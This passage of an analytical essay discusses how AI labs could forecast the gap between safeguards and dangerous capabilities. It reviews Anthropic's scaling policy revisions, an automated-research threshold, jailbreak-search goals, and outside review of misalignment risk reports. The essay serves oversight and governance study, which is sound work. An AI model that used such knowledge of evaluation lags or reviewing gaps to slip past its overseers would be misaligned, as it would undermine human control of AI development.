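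The lower tail of the margin is hard to forecast, but a lab can score forecasts of it. For a tenth percentile, the lab can penalize the forecaster 0.9 points for every month the actual margin falls below the forecast and 0.1 points for every month above. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their honest tenth percentile. The lab should record forecasts for every policy it considered, but it can score only those for the policy it adopted.

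### What the labs' policies require

Anthropic's early safety policies came close to a rule about margins. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only with the required safeguards in place. The policy also once included a safety buffer of 6× in *effective compute*, a measure that counts both added computing power and better algorithms.

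That buffer was a margin measured in effective compute instead of time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example in which effective compute normally grows 9× a year. At that rate, a 6× buffer lasts 9.8 months. If the rate of progress doubles, to 81× a year, the buffer lasts only 4.9 months. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. I think this was a fair description of the science, but uncertainty about the buffer's size is a reason to give a range. Anthropic instead replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect its models' capabilities.

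In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has yet to match their safety measures. The first promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so that promise covers only what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other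 cases.

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, thought in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better on balance for the company to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The new policy does produce some forecasts. Anthropic publishes dated safety goals, such as automating the search for jailbreaks by January 1, 2027. It had "moderate confidence" in that goal and finished 87 days early. These goals supply one of the two dates a margin forecast needs. The other is when the matching capability will arrive. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, but the policy doesn't require it to forecast that second date.

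Google's policy sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical capability levels, so its margin is measured in capability rather than months. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. These rules can stop a lab from going ahead without safeguards if the lab follows them and its tests work. But none of the three companies seems to require a forecast of how many months will separate the arrival of oversight from the arrival of dangerous capabilities. A lab would need that forecast to know early enough to move staff or delay a training run.

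Anthropic may get closer to this soon. Its October roadmap includes plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, not just on the release of dangerous models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Anthropic's November decision

Anthropic can already act on a forecast under its threshold for automated AI research, which it can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate they would without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest sustained rate seen without that help. In the second case, automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

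On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this doesn't contradict the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic judged that that model had not met the threshold.

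Waiting for observations would have delayed the decision, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. If the pace of progress doubles and a lab needs six months of results to be sure, by then it has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. In the first version of its filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

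Estimates of the acceleration had been close to the threshold since the summer. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called its central estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. If the errors had been symmetric, with a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), the chance that it did would have been 44%. A published range would have conveyed that uncertainty to readers better than "below 2" did.

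We can roughly estimate one margin. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include searching for jailbreaks better than its bug bounty participants do, and it met its goal of matching or exceeding them on October 6. That left a margin of 35 days before the announcement on November 10. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. If the models had crossed it by then, the safeguard came at least 83 days late. The plans also include ambitious security research and recording all critical AI development work, and the margin for the whole threshold depends on whichever part is ready last.

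I think Anthropic was right to act on a forecast, but it is hard to tell what action it took. The company was still "evaluating the implications" when it made the announcement. It didn't say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when, so nobody outside the company can score the forecast.

The policy's stronger requirements are also hard to apply when Anthropic counts the threshold as met because it expects future models to cross it. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed this threshold. If only future models will cross it, the requirement may not apply to any current model. A margin forecast tied to decisions would avoid this gap. The lab could, for instance, commit to an outside review as soon as it forecast a 50%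 chance of doubled progress within six months.

### Who checks the forecast?

A lab that forecasts its own margins has a stake in the result. Anthropic wrote its own research threshold, revised it in April and July 2026, and decided when it had met the threshold. The July revision made explicit that the threshold isn't met if AI help merely keeps overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. That change was reasonable, but a lab under pressure could find reasonable arguments for many such changes. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. GovAI considers the new reports and roadmaps valuable for transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

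Outside assessors are the most direct remedy. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Under the policy, they receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. Actual reviews have been less independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR used much more internal data in its later reviews, and in one it publicly disagreed with Anthropic's description of its own acceleration. So assessors can be candid under imperfect terms, but it would be unwise to depend on that when the findings are worse.

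Publishing the evidence would help more, but labs have a real reason to withhold some of it. METR could not share forecasts of metrics for future models, which Anthropic redacted along with other information that it thought could accelerate its competitors. A lab could get around this by giving its margin forecasts to an assessor and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. After a year or so, the lab would release the forecasts along with the dates on which the safeguards and capabilities arrived.

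A record like this would expose bias in a lab's forecasts fairly quickly. If the forecasts were three months too optimistic on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of five months, about 11 independent results would show the bias at two standard errors. Results for related thresholds at one lab aren't independent, so in practice it would take more.

Most of the dates would still come from the lab's own tests, so the lab should keep its old models and audits for later assessors to check. If the assessors found that capabilities had typically been present two months before the lab recorded them, the lab should subtract two months from the margins it calculates from its own records.
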